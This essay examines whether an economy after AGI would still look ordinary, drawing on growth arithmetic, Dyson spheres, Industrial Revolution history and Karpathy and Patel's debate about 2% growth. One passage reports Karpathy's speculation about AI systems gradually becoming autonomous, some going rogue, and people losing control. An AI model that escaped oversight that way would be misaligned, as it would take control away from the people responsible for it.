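# Would a fast-growing economy after AGI still look ordinary? The Industrial Revolution, the Dyson sphere and the limits of growth

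## Growth rates, doubling times and what "ordinary" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how fast the economy would grow after AGI. Some expect growth to stay around 2% a year, while others expect 30% or more. They also disagree about how strange the world would look, and some of those who expect 2% growth still expect it to look very strange.

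The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is one of them. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would leave the growth rate unchanged, as computers and mobile phones had. He also said it would be "very foreign to live in that kind of an environment". Patel expected growth to jump to something like 20%.

Most economists are closer to Karpathy on the growth rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, whose median forecast was that the US economy would grow 2.5% a year to 2050. Asked to assume very rapid AI progress, they raised that to only 3.5%, and the top of their 80% range for 2050 was 7%. Some pointed out that electrification and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity, and others that power plants and data centres take years to build. Several doubted that a developed economy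 could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. By contrast, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for a tenfold acceleration in growth and found none of the objections decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such an acceleration this century at about even.

### Real GDP and compound growth

Growth here means growth in real GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Suppose a country produces only bread, and sells 100 loaves at $1 each one year and 110 at $1.50 the next. Its bakers take in 65% more money, but real GDP rises by only 10%, because statisticians value both years' loaves at the same prices. When there are many products, they weight each one by its value. A better phone should also count as more output than a worse one, but statisticians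 find it hard to adjust for quality correctly.

The equivalent for the whole world is gross world product. Tom Davidson, who wrote about AI and growth in 2021 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes it as the number of people multiplied by their average income. World output can therefore double because there are twice as many people or because the same number of people have twice the income. Daily life would look very different in these two cases, even though the growth rate is the same.

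Growth compounds because each year's increase becomes part of the base for the next. An economy growing at an annual rate *g* is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting size after *t* years, and it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, which is 35 years at 2%. This shortcut is inaccurate at high rates. At 100% a year, it gives about eight months, but the true doubling time is one year.

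| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 17 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | 2,620 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times | 1.07 billion times |

Small differences in the growth rate add up. The extra percentage point in the economists' rapid-progress forecast would make the US economy of 2050 about 25% larger, $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. The growth in the lower rows of the table is different in kind. One year of 30% growth would be very good, but thirty in a row would make the economy 2,620 times its present size, which raises the question of what it would produce and what it would run on.

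Some writers use a continuous rate *r* instead of an annual one, so that output grows as exp(*rt*). The difference is negligible at 2%, but at 100% a continuous rate multiplies output by 2.7 in a year, while an annual rate doubles it.

### AGI, full automation and explosive growth

People define "AGI" differently, and the definition matters for growth. Karpathy told Patel that in OpenAI's early days the term meant a system that could do any economically valuable task, including physical ones, at least as well as a person. Later usage mostly dropped physical work. He called this a major concession, since he guessed that jobs people could do from home make up only 10% to 20% of the economy.

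Full automation is the more demanding condition, in which AI and robots can do all the physical and cognitive work that production needs. The case for very fast growth usually rests on something close to it. Davidson, for instance, has in mind AI that can replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting companies, and running and upgrading factories. Someone who predicts 2% growth after AGI and someone who predicts 30% after full automation could therefore both be right, if full automation arrives a few years after AGI.

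Davidson's essay for Open Philanthropy defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of 30% a year, about ten times the average since 1900. Erdil and Besiroglu keep the 30% figure but, to exclude recoveries, count a year only if real gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a catastrophe halved world output and the next year brought a 40% rebound, output would still be only 70% of its old peak.

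They also define output as what statistical agencies report, provided the agencies work at least as well as those of today's richest countries. A prediction of explosive growth is therefore partly a prediction about what those agencies will report. If the economy changed beyond recognition but competent statisticians, following standard practice, still reported 4% growth, then explosive growth would not have happened under this definition.

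In 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at at least 10%. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth would follow if it did. Only the second probability is relevant to the dispute about life after AGI.

### Four senses of "ordinary" and three observers

Someone who says the economy would still look ordinary may mean that the growth figures published in 2045 would not surprise a person who remembers those of 2015.

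Or they may mean daily life, such as whether people still go out to work, what they eat, who looks after their children and how much of their income goes on rent. Under rapid AI progress, with the economy growing at 3.5%, the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected the share of American adults in work or looking for it to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall to AI.

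Available technology is a separate matter, since people can own astonishing devices and still lead familiar lives. Davidson's essay for Open Philanthropy illustrates faster technological change by speeding up past examples tenfold. Britain and the United States took about 70 years, from 1880 to 1950, to bring electricity into their factories and homes. At ten times the speed, they would have taken seven. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000 and offered half an hour of talk after a ten-hour charge. By 2021, some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the speed, that change would have taken about four years.

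"Ordinary" can also describe the physical landscape, meaning whatever stands on the ground or circles in orbit, and the energy that flows through it. This landscape could change in ways that GDP statistics don't record. Some of the forecasters in the survey who expected high growth were unsure whether American industry in outer space would count towards US GDP.

Whether growth looks ordinary also depends on the observer. People living through it compare each year with the last and adapt along the way. Under steady 2% growth, one year differs little from the next, but over two centuries output multiplies about 52 times, and a visitor from the start of that period would recognise little. At 30%, ten years bring as much growth as 132 years at 2%, so even people living through it would start to find their surroundings unfamiliar, as the visitor does.

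An observer in space could see the Earth's light, heat and large structures, but not its prices or customs. Karpathy took this viewpoint when he told Patel that, seen from space, "we're in the middle of this firecracker event", in slow motion. He meant this as a reason to expect no break in the trend, because he thinks the explosion has been going on for centuries and the people inside it call it normal.

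A world can be ordinary in one of these senses and not in another, with unprecedented technology but a familiar growth rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario, AI in 2030 manages businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all housework and factory work faster than people. The median economist surveyed still expected growth of 3.5% a year under that scenario. The last full decade in which the United States averaged faster growth was 1992 to 2001.

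The opposite mismatch is also possible. If automated factories put nearly all their output into building more factories, real GDP might double every couple of years while an ordinary kitchen stayed the same.

### The Dyson sphere and the Kardashev scale

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, that astronomers look for other civilisations by their waste heat. He reasoned that population and industry growing at 1% a year would expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years, a very short time compared with the life of a star. Any industrial species that astronomers detected would therefore probably have stopped expanding long ago, having reached the limits of its matter and energy.

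In a solar system like ours, Dyson took those limits to be the mass of Jupiter and the whole output of the Sun. He checked whether using them was physically absurd. Taking Jupiter apart would need as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, the planet's mass would form a layer two to three metres thick, thick enough to live on and to hold the machinery for using the sunlight. From far away, the result would be a dark object about the size of the Earth's orbit, at 200 to 300 kelvin (roughly −70 to 30 °C). It would give off as much energy as the star inside it, but in the far infrared. Dyson said this may have happened in other systems, and explicitly did not predict it for ours.

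Dyson used the word "shell" in his paper, and many readers pictured a solid ball. He explained later that year that a rigid shell would be mechanically impossible and that he had imagined a loose swarm of objects, each on its own orbit. A Dyson sphere in this sense is any set of structures that captures most of a star's light, and a Dyson swarm is the practical form. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, describe a version in which vast numbers of separate collectors or mirrors beam their power by laser or microwave to wherever people want it.

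Nobody would have to plan a Dyson swarm as a single project. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, suggests that a swarm might grow piece by piece as a species spreads into space, much as a forest slowly closes its canopy. A resident of the solar system might notice only that there were more collectors this year than last. So far people have put very roughly a tenth of a square kilometre of solar panels into Earth orbit, which Wright estimates is enough to block about 10^−19 of the Sun's light.

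The name "Dyson sphere" comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 also proposed ranking civilisations by energy use. A Type II civilisation uses the output of its star and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy. Kardashev originally defined Type I as a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth" (reprinted in Ćirković 2016), with energy consumption of about 4 × 10^12 watts, so humanity belonged to it by definition. Later writers redefined Type I as using the energy supply of a whole planet, a standard humanity has not met.

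A decimal version of the scale, which grew out of a suggestion by the astronomer Carl Sagan, sets *K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10, where *P* is power in watts. Present human energy use is at about 0.73 and the full output of the Sun is at 2.06. Each step of 0.1 is a tenfold increase in power, so the gap is much wider than it looks.

Nachtrieb and Smith put human energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts).

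| | Power | Multiple of present human use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | about 20 terawatts | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | about 170,000 terawatts | about 8,500 |
| Total output of the Sun | about 3.8 × 10^26 watts | about 19 trillion |

The last row is so far from the one above it because the Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yet a factor of nineteen trillion is only about 44 doublings, so a Dyson sphere is a test for growth forecasts. Anyone who predicts steady doubling has to say whether growth stops before the forty-fourth doubling, continues without a matching rise in energy use, or carries industry into space to collect the Sun's light.

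## The Industrial Revolution seen from the year 1000 and from inside

World output has doubled about nine times since the year 1000. The first two and a half doublings took more than 800 years, and the rest took about 200. Growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution, the shift to machines and steam power that began in Britain around 1760. It is the closest historical parallel to the acceleration that some forecasters expect from AI, and Patel cited it to Karpathy as a precedent for a jump in growth.

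### World growth since the year 1000

Most long-run figures go back to Angus Maddison, an economic historian who spent decades estimating national incomes. In the OECD's *The World Economy*, he puts the rise in world output over the past millennium at nearly 300-fold, with 22 times as many people and 13 times the income per head. Progress before 1820 was slow. Over 820 years, population quadrupled and income per head rose by about half. The world totals in his tables give these averages:

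| Period | World growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1700 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 133 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93% | 75 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1998 | 3.0% | 23 years |

Newer data show much the same pattern. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), average income grew almost 14-fold between 1820 and 2020 (an increase of 1,271%). Population grew from about 1 billion to 7.8 billion over the same period, so total output rose roughly a hundredfold.

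At the growth rate of the year 1000, that hundredfold rise would have taken thousands of years, at least ten times as long as it did. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, puts typical population growth in farming societies at 0.1% a year. If income per head was flat, output grew at the same rate, and the rise would take about 4,600 years. Maddison's average output growth for 1000 to 1820, about 0.22% a year, gives 2,100 years. His figures for the previous millennium, when population grew by only a sixth and income per head did not grow, give about 30,000 years.

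The range is so wide because the early figures are poor. According to Newberry, researchers have mostly estimated ancient populations by educated guesswork, usually by adjusting older guesses, so few of the published series are independent. Many draw on a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who based their figures for before 10,000 BC partly on the population density of modern gorillas.

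Early incomes are even harder to estimate. For one of his two series in *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present*, DeLong (1998) inferred income before 1820 from population growth, assuming that the relationship between the two had never changed. In a review of Maddison's later book *Contours of the World Economy*, the economic historian Gregory Clark calls all its pre-1820 numbers "fictions". Maddison assumed that the poorest societies lived on $400 a head in 1990 prices, and 26 of his 27 income figures for the year 1000 lie between $400 and $450. Clark calculates that $400 would have bought about 1,500 calories of bread a day and nothing else, while anthropologists have recorded a median of 2,340 calories a day among surviving hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators. Clark points out that if Maddison had assumed $700 instead, his data would show no growth in income between the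 year 1 and 1820.

This dispute matters more for the history of living standards than for the growth of total output. If Clark is right and income per head did not rise, output grew only as fast as population, at 0.17% a year from 1000 to 1820 instead of 0.22%. No better world series has replaced Maddison's early one, and Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, updated in July 2026, still uses his growth rates for the years before 1820. For later periods too, estimates of historical incomes depend on which year's prices researchers use to compare countries, a problem that Bolt and van Zanden (2025) examine in *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*.

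One argument for a large acceleration relies on very little early data. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's work on explosive growth, takes it from a 1997 paper by Lant Pritchett. People below a certain income starve, so incomes can't have been below that level for long. Jones puts American income per head today at about 100 times the starvation threshold. At 2% a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 233 years. If growth had been that fast for any longer, people at the start would have been too poor to survive. Income growth must therefore have been close to zero for most of history, whatever the exact figures.

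### What a visitor from 1000 would recognise

A farmer from the year 1000 would recognize very little of the equipment in a modern city. The lighting, vehicles, screens and absence of animals would make no sense to them. The survival of children might be just as surprising. Maddison puts life expectancy at birth in 1000 at about 24 years, with a third of babies dying in their first year. By the end of the 20th century, life expectancy was 66.

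The farmer would also wonder who grew the food. Jones notes that agriculture has fallen from about half of American output to a couple of per cent. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn (about 1,600 tonnes) in 12 hours with one combine harvester.

As world output grew, almost every main sector began to make products that had not existed before, as Besiroglu told Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away*. People did not use their higher incomes to buy many more pre-industrial farmhouses. If someone had told the farmer that output would grow 300-fold, he might have pictured 300 times as much grain instead.

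Much else would be familiar to the farmer. People still eat bread, pay rent and taxes, marry and go to court. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) lists some of the physical work that machines would have to take over before they could run the whole economy, and the farmer would recognise its examples of poaching eggs, cutting hair and soothing crying toddlers. He might well find people practising his own religion too. Erdil told Patel that languages and religions depend heavily on accidents of history, while how cities look and how people spend their days depend more on economic conditions.

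### British growth as contemporaries lived it

Revised estimates suggest that the British economy grew more slowly when the machines arrived than historians once thought. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output grew about 2% a year between 1780 and 1801 and about 3% between 1801 and 1831. Nick Crafts and Knick Harley later cut these figures to about 1.4% and 1.9%. Much of that growth came from a rising population. Crafts estimated that output per head grew by only about 0.5% a year from 1801 to 1831. At that rate, it would take almost 140 years to double.

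Growth estimates were revised down largely because earlier ones had given too much weight to cotton and iron, whose production grew extremely fast but started small. An industry that makes up 3% of the economy and grows 10% a year adds only 0.3 percentage points to overall growth. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Kishtainy reports Crafts's finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were such a small part of the economy.

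Many workers had little reason to think they were living through an age of progress. According to Robert Allen, whose research Kishtainy summarises, output per worker rose in the early Industrial Revolution while real wages (pay adjusted for prices) stagnated, and the two began to rise together only after the middle of the 19th century. Mechanical looms ruined Manchester's hand-loom weavers, many of whom survived by working 18-hour days for collapsing wages. Clark also finds no gain in English real wages from 1550 to 1800, although the share of people living in towns rose from 3.5% to 20.3%.

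The best-known economists of the time did not foresee a break with the past. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, Thomas Malthus his essay on population in 1798 and David Ricardo his *Principles* in 1817, all while the Industrial Revolution was under way. Smith thought that a country could eventually acquire all the riches that its soil, climate and situation allowed, after which wages and profits would both be low. Malthus expected population to press against the food supply. Ricardo thought that farmers would have to farm worse and worse land, so food would become more expensive and rents would rise until profits were too low to encourage investment.

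The historian E. A. Wrigley argues in *People, Cities and Wealth* (1987) that these men not only overlooked the Industrial Revolution but held a theory of growth that ruled it out. Almost everything in their world came from the land, including food, wool, timber, firewood, and fodder for the horses that did the heavy work. Coal removed the limit set by land, because a mine can supply as much heat as a large forest while taking up hardly any ground.

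Recent statistical work supports them on the period before coal and steam took over. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay about AI and growth, summarises a 2025 paper by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson that fits a model to centuries of English data. Population, wages and capital all rose quickly from 1750. In an economy that still depended on land, rents should have soared, but they stayed almost flat, so land must have become less important. According to the essay, land held back the growth of towns and early industry until about 1800, when steam let producers use less of it. Ricardo's theory fitted the economy of the previous two centuries quite well, but that economy was disappearing as he wrote. The rise in wages in these data also conflicts with Allen's account of stagnating wages, so historians still disagree about what happened to pay.

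### How a rupture can be gradual

Someone looking back from today and someone alive in 1815 can disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past, even if both have the numbers right. If world output is now 100 times its level of 1820, then on a chart with a linear scale starting in the year 1000, the first eight centuries lie within the bottom 1% of the scale. The line looks flat for those centuries and then rises steeply over the last two.

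A person living in 1815 had much less evidence of the change. Growth of 0.5% a year raises income by 5% in a decade, and a bad harvest or a war could easily hide that. Over a life of 60 years it adds up to about 35%, which is noticeable but not a transformation. The growth rate itself also rose slowly, and no generation lived through the whole acceleration. The largest step between neighbouring periods in Maddison's figures is about 1.2 percentage points, and it took roughly half a century.

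The Industrial Revolution was also hard to see because fast growth began in a small part of the world. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre finds that the world economy started to accelerate only after 1820, so anyone watching only the world total would have seen no acceleration until about sixty years after the usual starting date.

People who expect AI to bring a rupture often use the distant view. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chart of life expectancy, income, energy use and other measures that are mostly flat until around 1800 and then rise sharply. The late part of such charts is solid, but the early part is less reliable. Although Clark has criticized Maddison, he has published a similar graph. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed with Clark that nothing in human history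 had come closer to a Big Bang, but thought his graph was "largely made up", since only a few crude income estimates exist for early periods.

The break can disappear if growth is plotted differently. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) describes a graph of the size of the world economy against its doubling time, with both on logarithmic scales. A steadily shortening doubling time can appear as a straight line on such a graph, and the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the trend. The analysis, which AI Impacts calls very crude, suggests that growth may have been speeding up for thousands of years and that this became obvious during the Industrial Revolution.

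### Multiplying the growth rate or adding to it

That longer acceleration is the basis for the most common argument from history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the long report behind his essay, notes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Simply extending this pattern would give 30% growth within a few decades. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) divides history into three ages, with annual growth below a hundredth of a per cent in the stone age, a fraction of a per cent in the agricultural age and a few per cent in the industrial age. It infers that a fourth age would bring sustained double-digit growth.

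Jones thinks that ratios of growth rates are misleading because they depend heavily on the starting rate, which nobody knows. The number of percentage points added hardly depends on it. Assuming a modern rate of 3%, the table shows what each way of measuring the first acceleration would predict for a second.

| Growth before the first acceleration | Multiple needed to reach 3% | Next rate if the multiple recurs | Next rate if the addition recurs |
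|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10 | 30% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 90% | 5.9% |
| 0.03% | 100 | 300% | 6.0% |
| 0% | infinite | infinite | 6.0% |

On Jones's reading, history shows that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points, but it has never risen by anything like 30. The two readings describe very different futures, because after 25 years an economy growing 6% a year is about four times its original size, while one growing 30% a year is about 700 times.

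Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive to the ancient growth rate and said he would lean on it less. He replied with a story about two economists in 1600, when growth had already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%. One says that another tenfold rise is possible. The other answers that growth has only ever risen by about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% growth would be absurd because the economy would double every 25 years. The second economist's argument sounds sensible but turns out to be wrong. To avoid absurdly low starting rates, Davidson also proposed counting only rates that lasted for several doublings of world output. This would exclude Maddison's first millennium, when output didn't double even once.

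The story shows that the addition rule can fail badly, but Davidson set it just before a multiplication he knew was coming. People who extrapolated acceleration at other dates did worse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. David Roodman wrote for Open Philanthropy that they chose the date as a joke, but the curve fitted past data well. Population growth then peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

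Neither rule explains why growth accelerated, and we can't choose between them without an explanation. Davidson offers this one. Before about 1880, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke when people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth there stopped accelerating. AI that could replace human workers and researchers would restore the loop, because an economy can turn extra output into extra AI systems without waiting for children to grow up. Davidson's argument for 30% depends much more on this loop than on the number ten.

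*Explosive growth from substitution* similarly compares labour today to land in 1800. Steam freed the British economy from its dependence on land, its scarcest input, and AI might do the same for labour. But the essay notes that labour has a far wider variety of uses than farmland ever had, and that labour's share of income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s. The land constraint had visibly loosened by the time British growth took off, while there is little sign yet of the labour constraint loosening.

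### Two centuries in two decades

Besiroglu recommended the Industrial Revolution to Patel as a guide to the new kinds of product that explosive growth would bring. Erdil objected that the Industrial Revolution was "very slow". At 30% growth a year, the hundredfold rise in world output over the two centuries since 1820 would take less than 18 years, and the rise in average income would take only ten.

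During the Industrial Revolution, people had time to adjust in ways that they would not have at the new pace. A weaver's children could learn a different trade, and an owner could wear out an old mill before building a new one. Jones doubts that an economy could rebuild itself fast enough to double productivity every two and a half years. The move from horses to aeroplanes left the world with many airports and few stables, and 25 years of 30% growth would require a larger change. Aeroplane owners and pilots would try to block that change.

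Jones also said that 25 years of 30% growth would, by his rounding, make people 1,000 times richer, whereas all of human history has brought Americans to about 100 times the starvation threshold. Davidson answered that this undercounts past progress, because between 10,000 BC and 1500 better technology mostly supported more people on the same land instead of making each person richer. He preferred to say that ten years of 30% growth would bring as much technical progress as the last hundred years. Jones accepted the point about population, but added that a decade of such growth seemed more plausible to him than a long run of it, since a century at 30% would multiply income 250 billion times.

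Davidson suggested that a hundredfold rise might not need much that is new. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, and the world average is about $10,000, so bringing everyone up to the level of the rich would be a hundredfold increase. He thought this would not take much new infrastructure. That is hard to believe, because the rich spend their money on things such as large houses and private jets, and eight billion people would need a great many of both. Jones objected that most countries don't fully use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that nobody had explained how AI would solve those problems.

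Technologies also differ in how long they take to develop, however fast the economy is growing. A nuclear weapon, for example, is much harder to develop than an axe. Epoch AI warns in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that a growth rate gives little idea of when any particular technology will arrive. It recommends choosing one technology, stating assumptions about the AI systems available, and estimating how long those systems would need to develop it.

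### Building an iPhone in the year 1000

Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu what it would take to build an iPhone in the year 1000. Even people who had the complete design, along with every textbook and patent behind it, couldn't make the phone. The chip needs extremely pure silicon, which requires special furnaces and chemicals, which other factories have to supply. The machines that print the circuits need lasers and nearly perfect lenses. The battery needs metals from mines that nobody has dug. A finished phone would have nowhere to charge and no network to join. Patel said it's unclear how anyone could do this without recreating most of the technologies in between.

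The group would also run short of people and money. Most workers in 1000 were growing food, so few were free to dig mines or grind lenses. An advanced chip factory now costs around $20 billion, which on Maddison's figures is several per cent of everything the world produced in 1000. The factory would also be useless without thousands of suppliers.

Knowledge often comes from production. Besiroglu pointed out that nobody twenty years ago had a design for the 2025 solar panel. Manufacturers learned to improve it by making panels, and better materials came from other industries. Erdil gave the example of the light bulb. Heating something until it glows is a simple idea, but Thomas Edison had to test many filaments to find one that lasted. He then had to build power stations and run lines to houses, because American homes in 1880 had no electricity. A perfect bulb design would have spared him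 only the filament tests.

The thought experiment is weaker as an argument about AI than it first appears, because an advanced AI system would start with today's mines, ports, power stations and chip factories, not those of the year 1000. Besiroglu expects AI systems to work through existing supply chains because that is far more efficient than building separate ones. Patel also reported a reply from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who is mainly concerned about when AI systems will have more physical power than people. Kokotajlo argued that, for this question, it makes little difference whether their robots come from new inventions or from building more factories. Either way, the speed of growth depends on how quickly existing machines can make new ones.

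## Karpathy and Patel on whether AGI would disappear into 2% growth

In his argument, Kokotajlo assumes that AI will speed up growth, but Karpathy doubts it. When Patel interviewed him in October 2025, Karpathy argued that AI, like earlier inventions, would not visibly change the growth rate. The two spent about ten minutes discussing whether this could be true of a machine that replaces workers.

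### The exchange of October 2025

Patel asked whether a million copies of Karpathy, running in parallel, would set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. Karpathy said yes, but that it would be "business as usual", because such an explosion has been going on for a long time. The Industrial Revolution automated physical work, and compilers, which turn code into instructions for a chip, later automated part of programming. Engineers have always used the latest tools to build the next ones, and Karpathy sees language models as another such tool, after search engines and code editors.

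Karpathy once expected to find AI in the GDP figures. When he couldn't, he looked for computers and mobile phones, which he thought had transformed the world, and couldn't find them either. He blames slow diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through the economy. The first iPhone, for example, had no App Store and lacked much of what makes a modern phone useful. A device takes many years to become good and widely owned, so its effects on GDP are spread over those years and averaged with the effects of everything else.

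The arithmetic supports him for technologies that spread slowly. Suppose an invention eventually makes the economy 5% larger. If it takes 25 years to spread, it adds only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, too little to notice on a chart. If it takes two years, it adds about 2.5 points a year, which would be easy to see.

Patel then asked whether Karpathy was extending the trend of the last ten thousand years, over which the growth rate has risen, or that of the last 200 or 300, over which Patel took it to be roughly steady. Karpathy had just agreed that AI would continue the accelerating trend, but he now chose the steady one and said he expected growth to stay at 2%. The steady period is also shorter than Patel suggested, since on Maddison's figures world growth averaged less than 1% a year until 1870.

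Patel objected that AGI is "labor itself". He meant a full replacement for a person, running on a server, rather than today's coding assistants. Companies are always short of talented people, he said, and AGI would be like adding 10 billion of them. Smart, experienced immigrants find jobs or start companies without anyone planning it, and he expects AI workers to do the same. He pointed to Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which had plenty of people and little capital and grew by more than 10% a year for decades.

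Karpathy replied that computers were labour too. They took over information processing from people, many jobs disappeared, and growth carried on as before. Self-driving cars are now doing the same with driving. He thought Patel was imagining a "God in a box", a complete and flexible mind that people could apply to any problem from the day it arrived. He expects AI to be good at some things and bad at others, and to enter the economy gradually. He said he could find no precedent in any statistics for a sudden jump.

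Patel's precedent was the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.2% to 2%. Karpathy was "a little bit suspicious" of this because records from before the Industrial Revolution are poor, though he said he had no strong opinion. He is right about the records, but Jones's argument from the starvation threshold shows that incomes must have grown very slowly for most of history even if the early figures are unreliable, so the precedent still holds.

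Patel also pointed out that someone looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would not have found one crucial invention behind the Industrial Revolution, yet growth still became about ten times faster. He expects the same of AI. Neither man is predicting a single dramatic moment, so they partly agree. Patel expects faster growth because he thinks AI would restart the loop between people and ideas that Davidson describes. Karpathy said he understood this view but did not feel it intuitively.

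### Ordinary statistics in a foreign world

Karpathy's forecast of 2% growth is compatible with his expectation that the world will be "extremely foreign". He told Patel that if he wrote science fiction about it, he would describe many competing AI systems that gradually become more autonomous, until some go rogue and others fight them off. He thinks the most likely outcome is that people gradually lose their understanding of what is happening and their control over it.

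Karpathy also said that the exponential would become "extremely vertical", which can happen without any rise in the growth rate. At a steady 2%, an economy of size 100 adds 2 in its first year. About 105 years later it has reached 800 and adds 16 a year. On a chart with a linear scale, the line keeps getting steeper although the growth rate never changes. He can therefore describe a slow-motion explosion, as seen from space, and still expect the measured growth rate to stay steady.

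But steady growth alone can't explain why the coming decades should feel stranger than past ones, because each generation living with 2% growth sees the same proportional rise in output as the one before. If life changes more than it did between 1990 and 2025, the reason must be a shift in what the economy makes or how it works, which the growth rate doesn't measure.

### What the missing computers prove

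Computers could be important without changing the growth rate if they replaced sources of growth that were fading. Suppose an economy grows 2% a year, with half a percentage point coming from electrification. If that contribution ends just as computers start to add half a point, growth stays at 2%, but without computers it would have fallen to 1.5%. Karpathy agreed when Patel summarised his position in nearly these terms, saying that the internet had helped the economy stay on its 2% path and that AI would do so too.

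We therefore can't infer from a flat growth rate how much computers contributed, because GDP data don't show what growth would have been without them.

The size of each contribution also matters. If ten technologies each add 0.2 percentage points to growth, one can fade and another replace it without anyone noticing. A technology that added ten points would be visible however many others contributed. The computer's invisibility in the growth figures is evidence that its effect was small or slow, but it doesn't show that a large and fast effect would also be invisible.

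Computers may also have had a visible effect on growth. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth then picked up in the mid-1990s, for about ten years, as companies bought personal computers and connected them to the internet. The decade of fast growth from 1992 to 2001 largely overlaps with that period. The increase was small and temporary, and the recovery from the recession of 1990–91 explains some of the growth, but an economist could start with those years when looking for the effect of computers.

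Applying Karpathy's method in 1750 is a harder test. An observer with perfect statistics who looked for the effects of the printing press, the compass and the blast furnace on the growth rate would have found no break, and would have predicted that steam would cause none either. Like the sceptical economist in Davidson's story about 1600, he would have been wrong, although his forecast would have seemed accurate for a lifetime.

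Karpathy's rule would have given the right answer for almost every other invention, because most technologies don't change the growth regime. But it gives the same answer for every technology, so we can't use it to identify an exception. To decide whether AI is one, we have to look at what AI does, which is why Patel's claim about labour matters.

### Labour, and the part that people still do

How much AI labour would add depends heavily on how complete the automation is. Karpathy expects companies to start with AI systems that handle about 80% of the calls at a call centre, while people take the rest and supervise the machines. Each employee could then cover five times as many calls. Patel raised the case in which AI does 99% of a job and the last 1% limits how much gets done. Each employee could then cover 100 times as much work and might earn far more, until AI learned to do the last 1%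 and the wage collapsed. In general, if AI does a fraction *a* of the work, output per worker can rise by a factor of up to 1/(1 − *a*), so most of the gain comes as *a* gets close to 1.

The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. Imagine that AI did for free all the work that people could do from home, which Karpathy put at 10% to 20% of the total. If the people it replaced were just as productive in other jobs, and everyone kept buying the same mix of things, the economy would become about 11% larger with a 10% share and 25% larger with a 20% share. Spread over 25 years, that would add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to growth and then stop, so on these assumptions Karpathy is roughly right.

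Adding Patel's 10 billion extra people to the workforce would not by itself bring lasting 20% growth. Economists often assume that 1% more workers, using the same machines and buildings, produce about 0.6% more output. If the world's workforce grew by the same proportion as a population rising from about 8 billion to 18 billion, output would rise by 63%. If investors equipped the new workers as well as everyone else, output would rise by 125%, which is only 8.4% a year over ten years. These figures leave out Patel's main point, which is that the new workers would also invent things and make more workers. To keep growing at 20%, the economy would need the number of AI workers to keep rising or their inventions to keep making everyone more productive.

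The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, wrote that he didn't think Karpathy had a defensible position on growth, partly because Karpathy was denying the premise of AGI. This is a fair criticism of the "God in a box" reply, because Patel asked what would happen if AI could do everything a person can, and Karpathy answered that AI would fail at some things. That may well be the more realistic forecast for the next few years.

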